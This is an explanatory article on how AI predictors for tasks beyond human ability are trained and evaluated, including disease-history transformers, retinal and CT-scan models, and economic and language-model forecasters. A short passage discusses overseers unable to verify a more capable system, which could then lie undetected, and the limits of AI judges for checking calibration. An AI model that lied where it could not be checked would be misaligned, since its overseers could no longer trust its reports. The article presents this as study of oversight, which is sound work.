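# AI systems for tasks beyond human ability: how medical predictors and long-run forecasters are built and checked

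## What makes a task beyond human ability, and why is the answer then hard to check?

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from answers that people have already supplied. For example, dermatologists label thousands of photographs of skin lesions, a program learns to reproduce the labels, and its builders test it against the labels of other dermatologists. This method does not work for some tasks that researchers now give AI systems, such as predicting which diseases a person will develop over the next twenty years, finding what doctors missed in a scan they read as normal, or forecasting the state of an economy decades from now. No expert can supply the answers beforehand, so there are no expert labels for training or testing the system.

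Builders of such systems instead train them on *outcome labels*, which are answers taken from a later event or a measurement rather than from anyone's judgement. Testers can also use events and measurements as *ground truth*, the correct answer against which they compare a system's output. How well this works depends on whether an event or measurement reveals the answer, and how soon.

### Three meanings of "superhuman"

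"Superhuman" can mean that a system does a task better than people do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the standard examples: Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997; later programs for Go and shogi; and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape more accurately than the most capable scientists. The word can also mean that a system does something people cannot do at all, such as telling a man's retina from a woman's in a photograph, or that it gives answers nobody can verify.

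A task can be beyond human ability even when people can check the answer. Deep Blue played chess better than any person, yet anyone who knows the rules can recognise a checkmate. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a report on holding AI systems to standards of truth, adds that people can find out which of two chess moves is better by having programs play on from each, and that scientists can check any single AlphaFold prediction with a laboratory experiment.

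A task can also be trivial to do but very hard to check. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), which takes seconds to propose and years to test on a population. A sudoku is slow to solve and quick to check, while the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to work out. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. One of his conditions for verifiability is that a check takes seconds, which a forecast for 2046 can't meet because the outcome won't be known until then.

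How easily an answer can be checked varies within subjects as well as between them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists short mathematical answers, runnable code and logic puzzles among the tasks that a machine can check easily. Open-ended writing often has neither a single right answer nor a rule for finding one, so developers rely on human preferences or on a model that imitates them. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a "post-comprehension regime" in which people can no longer write hard enough test questions, confirm a reference answer or judge a whole solution. In mathematics, for example, a reader who cannot certify a fifty-page proof may still be able to confirm that one particular step does not follow.

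### MYCIN: specialists as the answer key

Two historical medical systems show how much the source of the ground truth matters. In the 1970s a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the microbe. MYCIN was an expert system, which means it applied a large set of if-then rules. Its builders took the rules mainly from the experience of infectious-disease specialists and added material from published cases and hospital records.

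Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten patients with meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked difficult cases from a county hospital's files. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received, making ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated each of the hundred prescriptions as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. They did not know who had written which, or that one prescriber was a computer.

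The specialists accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, against an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members and 30% for the student. MYCIN received only two more favourable ratings than the best faculty member, 52 out of 80 against 50, and the comparison covered only ten cases, so the safe reading is that it was about as good as the specialists.

The 65% measures agreement with specialists. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter on the MYCIN studies by the program's builders, they counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be wrong. They didn't rely on patient outcomes because patients sometimes die despite the best available treatment and sometimes recover despite the wrong one. Yu and colleagues also used one check that didn't depend on the panel, which was whether the prescribed drugs would have worked against the microbe that the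 laboratory eventually found. MYCIN passed in all ten cases, but so did three of the faculty members and the original treating doctors, who tended to prescribe several broad-spectrum drugs at once. This check can't be the whole standard, because it rewards prescribing as many drugs as possible.

The evaluators also disagreed with each other. Two chosen at random gave the same verdict on a prescription only 59% of the time. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as four of the evaluators would have done. The other four wanted a second drug as well and rejected MYCIN's choice, so no prescription could have satisfied all eight. This is a general limit of grading by experts, since even a program better than every specialist on the panel would have lost marks wherever its prescriptions differed from theirs.

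### Retinal photographs: a measurement as the answer key

Four decades later, a Google team studied what photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, reveal about the rest of the body. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) describes how they trained a neural network on photographs from 284,335 patients, together with recorded facts such as each patient's age and sex. The network started with random settings, and no doctor specified what it should look for. For each photograph, the network produced an estimate, and the training program compared it with the recorded fact and adjusted the settings slightly to reduce the error.

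The network was tested on 12,026 patients from UK Biobank, a large British health study, whose photographs were not used in training. Its estimates of age were off by 3.26 years on average. The *baseline*, a simple forecast that a system must beat to show any skill, was to guess the average age for everyone, which gave an average error of 7.06 years. In predicting sex, the network reached an AUC of 0.97, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

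Eye doctors had not thought it possible to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, write that clinicians know of no distinct differences between male and female retinas. The result was still easy to check because the answer existed outside the photograph. A patient's birth year and sex are on file, so researchers can compare the network's estimate with the record without knowing which features of the image the network used.

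A check of this kind is informative because a predictor can fail it. In the Google study, the network barely beat the baseline on HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar (its error was 1.39 percentage points, against 1.67 for the baseline). *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health* (Wu and Liu, 2022) reviews a later attempt to predict 47 bodily traits from the retina, which could not predict thyroid function or blood cell counts at all. Korot and colleagues repeated the prediction of sex with an automated tool that needs no programming. They got 86.5% of cases right on UK Biobank photographs but 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where many patients had eye disease.

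The recorded labels used to check a network can also be wrong. For one test photograph in their study, the recorded sex differed from the patient's genetic sex. The network's answer matched the genetic sex but counted as an error.

### How to score a prediction

Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that testing is a kind of prediction, because a test score matters only as a sign of how the system is supposed to perform later, in use. Builders therefore divide their data into *training data*, from which the system learns, and *test data*, which are kept out of training and used to score it. If both come from the same population, the score is weak evidence of how the system will perform at other hospitals or in other years. *External validation* tests the model on people, places or years that were not used to build it, as with the Moorfields photographs.

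*Leakage* spoils such tests by giving a model information in training or testing that would not be available in real use. *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children* deliberately demonstrates the effect with an example that is easier to spot than most real cases. The researchers wanted to identify children with leg pain, and their data included a column for the site of the pain, in which one possible entry was "no pain". The model scored a perfect AUC of 1.000 with that column and about 0.96 without it.

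The AUC measures *discrimination*, a model's ability to tell people who had the outcome from people who did not. Across all possible pairs of one person from each group, it is the share in which the model gave the higher risk to the person who had the outcome, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the predicted risks, not their size. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with an AUC of 0.91 that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91. But doctors often recommend more extensive surgery when the probability is 10% or higher, and after the division even a woman at extreme risk would fall below that threshold.

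*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the events that a forecaster gives a 30% chance should happen. Medical machine-learning studies omit calibration more often than any other measure, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery.

The *Brier score* reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. Someone who says 50% every time scores exactly 0.25.

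Suppose it rains on 40% of days in a town, and two forecasters, Ana and Ben, each estimate the chance of rain for each of five days. Ana always says 40%, the base rate, or long-run frequency, of rain.

| Day | Rain? | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | yes | 40% | 90% |
| Tuesday | no | 40% | 70% |
| Wednesday | no | 40% | 60% |
| Thursday | yes | 40% | 80% |
| Friday | no | 40% | 60% |
| **AUC** | | 0.5 | 1.0 |
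| **Brier score** | | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Ana's calibration is perfect because she forecast a 40% chance of rain on each of five days and it rained on two of them. But her forecasts don't help anyone decide which day to take an umbrella. The two rainy days and three dry days make six rainy-dry pairs, and Ana gave both days in every pair the same forecast, so her AUC is 0.5. Her Brier score is (2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16) / 5 = 0.24.

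Ben gets all six pairs in the right order, but he expects far too much rain: his average forecast is 72%. The exaggeration costs him so much that Ana, who knows nothing about any particular day, has the slightly better Brier score. If he kept his ordering and lowered the numbers to 80, 30, 20, 70 and 20%, his score would fall to 0.06. A single measure can therefore flatter either of them. (Five days are of course far too few to judge anyone's calibration in earnest.)

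### When the truth appears

All of these measures require knowing the outcome, so the most useful way to sort tasks beyond human ability is by when the outcome becomes known.

Sometimes another measurement gives the answer right away, as it does for age and sex in the retinal study and for the shape of a protein. Testers can then score thousands of answers in an afternoon.

For other questions, such as next week's weather, the result of an election or the next unemployment figure, the answer comes within days or months. Testers have to record the forecasts before the event and wait, but they can repeat this many times and build up a track record for each forecaster.

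Some outcomes take years or decades to occur. Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict heart attacks and other major cardiovascular events within five years of the photograph. They did not have to wait, since UK Biobank had already followed its participants, but with only 150 events in the test group, the evidence was much weaker than for age. The AUC was 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.65 to 0.74, close to the 0.72 of an established European risk calculator. Models that learn from whole disease histories extend the same method to twenty years. By the time a team can check a new twenty-year forecast made today, others will have long since replaced the system that made it.

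For some questions the answer never appears. Evans and colleagues mention the effect of minimum-wage laws on unemployment and the frequency of life in the observable universe, on which informed people can disagree without any of them making an obvious mistake. The answer also never appears for any question about a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened had someone acted differently. For example, if a patient took one drug, no one can observe what would have happened had that patient taken another instead.

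Studying a system's answers more closely is not enough to show whether its probabilities are well calibrated. Suppose it gives each of a thousand claims that no one can check a 50% chance of being true. Its calibration is perfect if half the claims are true, but every probability is 50 points too high if none are. The output is the same in both cases, so any method based only on the output must give the same estimate of the calibration error, and that estimate will be off by at least 25 points in at least one case. Searching the answers for contradictions can expose some errors, but it would find none here.

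*The Verification Tax* (2026) proves a general version of this argument for the worst case. The proof covers any signal that comes from the model itself, such as its stated confidence or the agreement among its repeated answers. It also covers a second AI model, however capable, that grades the first using only the questions and answers. The theorem does not apply to a judge with independent knowledge of the facts, because that knowledge serves as ground truth, but no such judge is available for questions that nobody has answered.

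Evans and colleagues describe a choice facing people who oversee a system that understands a subject better than they do. The overseers can penalise every claim they cannot verify and lose the benefit of the system's better understanding, or they can accept such claims and leave the system free to lie. Evans and colleagues consider it "very unclear" whether the simplest approach would work, which is to train the system to be truthful where people can check and hope it remains truthful where they cannot.

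## How is a medical predictor trained when no doctor can supply the answers?

Builders of medical predictors use old records, in which the outcomes are already known. They hide everything after a certain point, have a model predict what comes next, and use the hidden part as the outcome label. For example, no doctor can say which of today's fifty-year-olds will have Parkinson's disease at seventy, but the medical records of people who were fifty in 2000 already show which of them did.

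Shmatko, Jung and colleagues did this for nearly every catalogued human disease at once in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025). They trained a model called Delphi-2M on the health histories of 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, the British study that also supplied the retinal photographs.

### A medical history as a sequence of tokens

Delphi-2M is a modified version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. In Delphi-2M, most tokens are diagnoses, written as codes from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases (E11 is type 2 diabetes, for example). Each diagnosis is paired with the person's age in days when the disease first appears in the record. There are 1,256 diagnoses, plus death. Other tokens give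 sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking, which the model uses as inputs but does not predict. With ages converted to years, a woman's record might begin: female, 0; chickenpox, 4.1; asthma, 11.7; depression, 33.2.

GPT-2 encodes each word's position in a text. Position is not enough for a medical history, where two consecutive diagnoses may be a week or twenty years apart. Shmatko and colleagues therefore replaced it with the person's age, encoded as sine and cosine waves of different frequencies.

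The researchers also had to deal with long gaps in the records. A healthy person may go from 25 to 45 without a new diagnosis, and since the model calculates risks only when it reaches a token, it would still be using the risks of a 25-year-old. The researchers therefore added "no event" tokens at random times to every record, one every five years on average. These carry no medical information, but they let the model update the risks as the person ages. A user can also insert one on any date to get the risks for that date.

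The network turns each token and age into a list of 120 numbers. Twelve layers then combine each list with those of earlier tokens, giving some earlier tokens more weight than others. In the trained model, a cancer diagnosis keeps its weight for years, while septicaemia (a life-threatening infection of the blood) soon loses it. The network can't use anything later than the point of prediction, or anything with the same date as the diagnosis it is predicting, because one diagnosis from a hospital visit could reveal another. Delphi-2M has 2.2 million adjustable settings, which is tiny for a language model. The team tried other sizes and found that about two million worked best for this amount of data.

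### Rates and waiting times

At each token, the network produces a score for every possible next event, and the exponential of that score is the event's *rate*, written λ. A rate of 0.02 a year means that about 20 of every 1,000 people with the same risk will get the disease within a year. In the model, each disease has a random waiting time that tends to be shorter when its rate is higher, and the disease with the shortest waiting time happens first.

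Suppose there were only three diseases, and a person's yearly rates for them were 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005, which add up to Λ = 0.035. Delphi-2M assumes exponential waiting times, so the chance that the person gets none of them within T years is exp(−ΛT). For ten years that is exp(−0.35), or 70.5%, which leaves a 29.5% chance of at least one disease. The chance that the disease with the 0.02 rate comes first is its share of the total rate, 0.02/0.035, or 57%.

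Training uses the same formulas in reverse. Suppose the record shows that the next event was disease j, after T years. The likelihood that the model gave to exactly this is the chance of nothing happening for T years multiplied by the rate of disease j:

likelihood = λⱼ × exp(−ΛT)

The *loss*, the number that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the likelihood:

loss = −log λⱼ + ΛT

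The first term of the loss is smaller when the model gave a higher rate to the disease that occurred. The second is larger when the model assigned higher rates overall and when more time passed before anything happened, because it multiplies the sum of the rates by that time. This keeps the model from doing well by predicting a high risk of everything for everyone. In the example, if disease one occurs after four years, the loss is 3.91 + 0.14 = 4.05. If the rarer disease three occurs instead, the loss is 5.44. (Shmatko and colleagues split the loss into one part for which event came next and one for when, but the sum is the same.)

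Minimizing this loss moves the model's predicted rates towards the frequencies in the records. For example, suppose a group of people have histories that give the model no reason to assign them different rates. Their waiting times add up to 1,000 years, during which they receive 20 diagnoses of disease one. If λ is the predicted yearly rate of that disease, the part of the total loss that depends on it is −20 log λ + 1,000λ, which is smallest when λ is 20/1,000, or 0.02 a year. The calculation doesn't use a doctor's estimate. The training program adjusted the network's settings 200,000 times, each time using a batch of 128 histories.

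This assumes that the rates stay constant between one token and the next. That is reasonable for a few years but not for decades, because the risk of most diseases climbs steeply with age, so the ten-year figure of 29.5% is a simplification. The "no event" tokens also make the assumption safer by keeping the gaps between tokens short.

### Sampling whole futures

To simulate events beyond the next one, the program draws a random waiting time for each disease and picks the disease with the shortest. With the three rates above, one draw might give 34.7, 10.5 and 6.1 years, so disease three would come first even though it had the lowest rate. The program adds that disease to the history, the network calculates new rates, and the program draws again. These steps repeat until the simulated person dies or reaches 80, the age limit the researchers set because they had few records beyond it.

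Each run gives one possible future. After many runs for the same person, the share of futures that include, say, a heart attack before 75 estimates that person's risk of having one. This works badly for rare diseases, as Solo, McDermott and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* for similar models trained on hospitals' electronic health records (EHR). If an outcome affects one patient in 10,000, a patient at ten times the average risk has a one in 1,000 chance of it. There is about a 90% chance (0.999 to the power of 100) that the outcome will never occur in 100 sampled futures, in which case the patient's estimated risk will be zero, the same as almost everyone else's. Drawing many more samples takes a lot of computing. Solo and colleagues needed more than 1,500 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors to reproduce an earlier team's procedure.

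The remedy is to use the probabilities the model calculates at each step, instead of only counting whether the outcome occurred. In one version, the program blocks the outcome from occurring in a simulated future but records its probability at each step. If those probabilities were 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.1%, the risk for that future is 1 − 0.999 × 0.998 × 0.999, or about 0.4%, where plain counting would have given zero. Across 11 clinical outcomes, this method and a simpler one that adds up the probabilities matched the accuracy of 100 ordinary samples with a median of 2.5 to 3.4 times less computation, and more than 80 times less for the rarest outcomes. Both methods estimate the model's prediction more precisely, but the estimate will still be wrong if the model's probabilities are wrong.

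### How well Delphi-2M predicts

Shmatko and colleagues kept back the histories of another 100,639 Biobank participants for validation. They calculated the AUC for each disease separately for men and women and within five-year age bands. The age bands make the test stricter, because for most diseases a model can get a respectable AUC just by ranking old people above young ones, which hardly helps within a narrow band.

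The average AUC was 0.76, and 97% of diagnoses were above 0.5. Some of this accuracy comes from related diagnoses that people often receive within weeks of each other, as an illness develops or as doctors refine what they first recorded. The last of these is easy to predict from the others. When the researchers gave the model only information from at least ten years before the diagnosis, the average fell to 0.70.

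For external validation, the researchers applied the finished model, without retraining, to 1.93 million Danes aged 50 to 80. They gave it diagnoses up to the start of 2016, skipped a year to exclude illnesses already under investigation, and scored its predictions against new diagnoses in 2017. The average AUC was 0.67, which is not comparable with the 0.76 because that figure comes from an easier test. In a test of the same design on Biobank participants, the model scored 0.69, so moving to another country lowered its AUC by 0.02, even though the Danish data contained nothing about smoking, drinking or weight.

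These are averages over hundreds of diseases, and doctors already have good tools for some of them. Delphi-2M did about as well as the risk scores in routine use for cardiovascular disease and dementia, and better than those for death. It predicted diabetes less well than a single blood marker, HbA1c. This is unsurprising, since doctors use HbA1c to diagnose diabetes and Delphi-2M has no blood test results, but it shows that a long medical history can be less predictive than one relevant measurement. All these comparisons were with risk scores, biomarkers and other programs, not with doctors. A doctor with the right calculator can match Delphi-2M on heart disease. It exceeds human ability mainly in breadth, since nobody can work out consistent risks for a thousand diseases at once.

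The sampled futures were much more accurate for populations than for individuals. The researchers gave the model the records of more than 63,000 participants from the validation group up to the age of 60 and sampled one future for each. Together, these futures reproduced the actual disease rates at ages 70 to 75 well. For individuals, 17% of the diagnoses sampled for the first year were correct, compared with 12–13% for a baseline that used only age and sex. After twenty years, the model's figure had dropped below 14%, so most of its small advantage was gone. A health service could use such forecasts to plan for the number of stroke patients in 2045, but they would tell a person only a little more than age and sex would about whether they will be one of those patients. Shmatko and colleagues write that chance strongly influences the predictions and that a range of outcomes is possible for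 any one person.

### What the model picked up from the way the data were collected

A model trained on recorded outcomes learns the patterns in the records, including biases from how people came to be included. Shmatko and colleagues found several such biases in Delphi-2M.

UK Biobank recruited most of its participants between the ages of 40 and 70. Everyone in the study had survived until recruitment, so the data contain childhood illnesses but no childhood deaths. As a result, the model's mortality estimates for younger ages are far too low. Diseases that often kill, such as cancers, are also underrepresented at those ages, because people who died of them before recruitment never joined.

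Because of the survival problem, deaths appear in the data only from the day of recruitment, which is also when Biobank staff recorded weight, smoking and drinking. A model could easily learn that having one's weight recorded raises the risk of dying. To prevent this, the researchers randomly shifted the dates of these tokens, from up to 20 years earlier to up to 40 years later. They think this probably also weakened the real effects of these factors in the model.

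Another bias comes from missing sources. Biobank drew its records from hospitals, family doctors, death and cancer registries and the participants' own reports, but not every source was available for every person. One hospital diagnosis shows that a person's hospital records are in the data, so the model predicts that other hospital diagnoses are more likely to appear. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the rates it predicts are on average ten times higher for people who have other hospital records than for people who have none. Some of that difference is real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but some of it reflects only which records were available.

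The Danish test is only partly reassuring on this point. A model that relied mostly on the quirks of Biobank's files should have done much worse in another country. But the Danish diagnoses came from a national hospital register, so nearly everyone with a recorded history had been diagnosed in a hospital. If the model exaggerated all these people's disease rates by a similar factor, the AUC would not show it.

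Biobank's volunteers are also healthier, wealthier and more often white than the British population, and the model has little to go on for people over 80. (How shortcuts and biased labels can mislead a predictor more generally is a larger subject.)

Shmatko and colleagues also warn against reading the model's associations as causes. For one participant, a series of digestive diagnoses raised the predicted rate of pancreatic cancer nineteenfold. Those diagnoses may have been early signs of the tumour, in which case treating them would not have prevented it. Delphi-2M can simulate a patient's likely future, but not how a doctor's intervention would change it. That is a counterfactual question, which usually takes a randomised trial to answer. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models in healthcare*, treat forecasting a patient's course and comparing treatments as separate abilities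 that need separate evidence. They reviewed models that simulate how patients change over time and found most studies were still retrospective, limited to one task, or preclinical.

### ALADYNOULLI: the same labels, a different model

ALADYNOULLI, published in *Nature* in 2026, also learns from recorded diagnoses, but its structure is easier to interpret. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Bayesian Framework Integrates Health Records and Genetics to Predict Risk* (2026), its developers applied it to more than 683,000 patient records from UK Biobank and two American collections, Mass General Brigham and All of Us. It covers 348 diseases and uses diagnoses, age and polygenic risk (the combined effect of many small genetic differences).

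The model describes each person as a changing mixture of 21 *signatures*, which are groups of diseases that tend to occur together. Each signature has its own probability for each disease at each age. According to *Aladynoulli Documentation*, the model calculates a person's probability of a disease by multiplying the person's share of each signature by that signature's probability of the disease, adding the results, and multiplying the sum by a constant that sets the overall level.

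In an invented example with only two signatures, a man is 30% "cardiovascular" and 70% "other", and the yearly probability of a heart attack is 4% under the first and 0.2% under the second. With the constant left at 1, his probability is 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 0.2%, or 1.34%. If new diagnoses raise his cardiovascular share to 60%, his probability rises to 2.48%, and a doctor can see that the larger share caused the increase. In Delphi-2M, the corresponding change would be spread over twelve layers of arithmetic, although researchers can estimate how much each diagnosis contributed by removing it and running the model again.

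In the model, a person's shares can change only smoothly over time, and the person's genes shift their average level. Training sets the signatures, the genetic effects and the constant. To make a prediction for a new patient, the developers keep these fixed and fit only the patient's own shares to the diagnoses so far. They used complete histories to study the biology of disease, but to test prediction they used only what was in the record at the time of each prediction, because shares fitted to a complete history would already reflect the diagnoses being predicted.

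For breast cancer within one year, ALADYNOULLI reached an AUC of 0.782, against 0.549 for the Gail model, an established risk calculator. Dana-Farber Cancer Institute's *Clinical Risk-Assessment Model Predicts Future Diseases Based on Existing Patient Data* reports that ALADYNOULLI also beat three standard cardiovascular calculators (PCE, QRISK3 and PREVENT) over ten years. The ten-year results are stronger evidence, because within a single year the record may already contain traces of the tests that lead to the diagnosis. The same problem raised Delphi-2M's scores for the next event. The documentation from ALADYNOULLI's developers lists analyses that guard against this by leaving out up to six months before the outcome.

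The signatures can also be checked without predicting anything. As expected, people who carry the gene variants for familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited form of very high cholesterol, have a larger share of the cardiovascular signature. In Mass General Brigham's *A New Model Reveals Hidden Disease Signatures and Predicts Health Outcomes*, the lead author, cardiologist Sarah Urbut, says that the signatures were highly similar across the three collections, which is good evidence that they reflect more than the quirks of one hospital's files. Giovanni Parmigiani, one of the senior authors, says that the team "painstakingly curated" the signatures, so they also depend on human judgement.

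The two models' predictive performance is hard to compare because they use different disease codes, and their published AUCs cover different time horizons and groups of people. ALADYNOULLI's developers see its predictions as complementing Delphi-2M's, according to ASCO AI in Oncology.

### Pancreatic cancer on scans that looked normal

A predictor can also forecast a later outcome directly from an image, as the Google network did when it predicted heart attacks from retinal photographs. A 2026 Mayo Clinic study, *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting*, applied this design in a system called REDMOD to detect pancreatic cancer, which doctors usually find too late.

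The researchers worked backwards from the outcome. They found 219 patients with pancreatic cancer who, at least three months before diagnosis, had had an abdominal CT scan that a radiologist read as showing no sign of the disease. BMJ Group's *Offers potential to shift diagnosis to early stage, treatable disease, say researchers* reports that 87 of the scans were taken 3 to 12 months before diagnosis, 76 were taken 12 to 24 months before, and 56 were taken earlier still, up to about three years before. For comparison, the team used scans of 1,243 people who had not developed the cancer up to three years later, matched by age, sex and date of scan.

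REDMOD first outlines the pancreas automatically. It then measures the tissue's texture, which is how brightness varies across it at fine and coarse scales. A group of classifiers uses 40 of these measurements to produce a score. Since cancers made up only 156 of the 969 training scans, the researchers balanced the data with artificial cancer cases interpolated between real ones. Nearly all the useful measurements came from filtered versions of the image that separate fine patterns from coarse ones. Without the filters, the AUC dropped from 0.82 to 0.74.

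REDMOD was tested on 493 scans not used in training, 63 of them from patients later diagnosed with cancer. It found 73.0% of the cancers, at a median of 475 days before diagnosis, while radiologists who read the same scans found 38.9%. For scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, REDMOD found 68.0% and the radiologists found 23.0%, but that group must have been small, since the whole study had only 56 such cases. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the readers were two abdominal radiologists with three years of experience after residency.

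The researchers' choice of scans put the radiologists at a disadvantage. Mayo Clinic states that all of the scans had originally been interpreted as normal, so the test excluded any cancer that a radiologist had spotted the first time. The result is strong evidence that REDMOD can find cancers that radiologists miss, but this exclusion means it doesn't show that REDMOD reads abdominal scans better than they do.

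It is also unclear what REDMOD detects. The researchers describe it as finding cancer at "stage 0", but the label records only that a patient was later diagnosed. Two years before the diagnosis, the texture might come from a tumour too small to see, or from another change in the pancreas that makes a tumour more likely. The test would give the same score either way, but the difference matters to a surgeon deciding whether there is anything to remove.

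False alarms are the larger obstacle. REDMOD correctly cleared 81.1% of the people without cancer in the test and wrongly flagged the other 19% or so. It cleared similar shares of two outside groups, 81.3% of 539 people and 87.5% of 80. These groups tested only false alarms, not whether REDMOD finds cancers at other hospitals. A 19% false-alarm rate matters more when the cancer is rarer among the people scanned. About one in eight people in the test set were later diagnosed with the cancer, far more than in any ordinary group of patients. The table applies the same 73.0% and 81.1% to 100,000 people at that frequency and at two lower ones chosen for illustration.

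| Share who will develop the cancer | Cancers found | False alarms | Flagged people who have a cancer coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8% (the test set) | 9,300 | 16,500 | 36% |
| 1% | 730 | 18,700 | 3.8% |
| 0.1% | 73 | 18,900 | 0.4% |

In the last row, about 260 people would get an alarming result for each one who was going to develop the cancer. Doctors could not tell them apart by looking at the scans, because REDMOD is meant for scans that look normal. The researchers therefore want to test it next in people at high risk, such as those with unexpected weight loss and newly diagnosed diabetes.

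Systems that look for tumours already present on a scan can produce far fewer false alarms. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes a system called PANDA that correctly cleared 99.9% of people without the cancer in a study of 20,530 consecutive patients. At that rate, 100,000 scans would produce about 100 false alarms instead of nearly 19,000. But the review found no study showing that using AI to read pancreatic scans leads to earlier-stage diagnoses or longer survival.

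## How are systems built to forecast social and economic events?

Developers train social and economic forecasting systems, like medical predictors, on past records with the later part hidden. The systems differ mainly in their training data, which may be records of people's lives, series of numbers such as monthly unemployment rates, or text, especially news. Text is the most flexible because it covers one-off events, such as a change of prime minister, that have no earlier series of numbers to project forward.

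### life2vec: a life as a sequence of events

*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system called life2vec, which treats a person's life as a text. The researchers built it from Denmark's national registers, which hold dated records of work, income, residence, education and health for about six million people. They turned each event recorded from 2008 to 2015 into a short artificial sentence. A salary payment, for example, became tokens for the income level (one of 100), the job, the industry and the place. Each event also carried the person's age and the number of days since 1 January 2008.

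Training had two stages. In the first, the program hid some of the tokens, and the model learned to fill them in from the rest. It also learned to tell whether events were in the right order. This stage needs no outcome labels, but the model still learned a good deal about the data. For example, the 100 income levels started out as arbitrary symbols, and by the end the model had arranged them in perfect order.

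In the second stage, the outcome label was whether a person survived the four years after 1 January 2016. Savcisens and colleagues limited this task to people aged 30 to 55, whose deaths are hard to predict. They also adjusted the training and the score for people who had emigrated or gone missing, because nobody knew whether they had survived.

The researchers scored life2vec with a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares yes-or-no predictions with outcomes (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). It scored 0.41, 11% above baselines that included life tables and simpler neural networks. This is a real improvement, but the predictions are still far from reliable for any one person. Much of the performance probably comes from the register data, because a simpler network trained on the same records came close to life2vec at predicting answers to four personality questions. life2vec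 was clearly better on only two of them.

All the deaths in the test also fell within the same four years in one country, so the score can't show how well the model would have done during a pandemic or a deep recession.

### Extending a series of numbers

life2vec estimates one person's chances, so it is no help to someone who wants next year's inflation rate. For that, a forecaster can start from the series itself. Newer models learn from large collections of series which patterns tend to continue, and can then extend a series that was not in their training data.

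*TimeBraid* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) joins a model of this kind to a language model, so that a user can supply both numbers and a sentence of context. In one example, the user gives 96 hours of load on a computer server and mentions that new software has just gone live. TimeBraid rescales the series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean), cuts it into short stretches, and predicts each stretch from those before it. For each point, it gives a central forecast and nine quantiles, such as the level that the true value should stay below nine times out of ten.

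All such models assume that the future will resemble the past in some way, and the rescaling shows how large the errors can be when it doesn't. Suppose unemployment has averaged 4% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and a crisis then pushes it to 14%, which is 20 standard deviations above the mean. A forecast of 4% has a squared error of 400 on the rescaled series, compared with about 1 in an ordinary month.

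Wang and colleagues found that breaks of this kind made the training loss jump by orders of magnitude and disrupted what the language model was learning, so they compressed extreme values (20 becomes about 3.7) and capped the loss from any single example. These changes made training stable but also limit how much the model can learn from rare breaks, which are often what people most want an economic forecast to predict.

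TimeBraid had the best average rank for squared error on Time-MMD, a benchmark with time series from nine domains. It roughly matched the best existing models on GIFT-Eval, another forecasting benchmark. A rank only compares models, so it doesn't show whether the forecasts were accurate enough to use.

### One question through a language-model forecaster

A language-model forecaster takes a question in ordinary words and returns a probability. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) describes the January 2026 version of a system from a company called Cassi. (Superforecasters are people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments.) Both systems run existing language models, such as OpenAI's o3, through a series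 of steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that Cassi's design had changed little by July, when the system led ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard.

In one question, Alur and colleagues asked their system whether an index of American corporate bonds would show a positive total return between 21 July and 20 August 2024.

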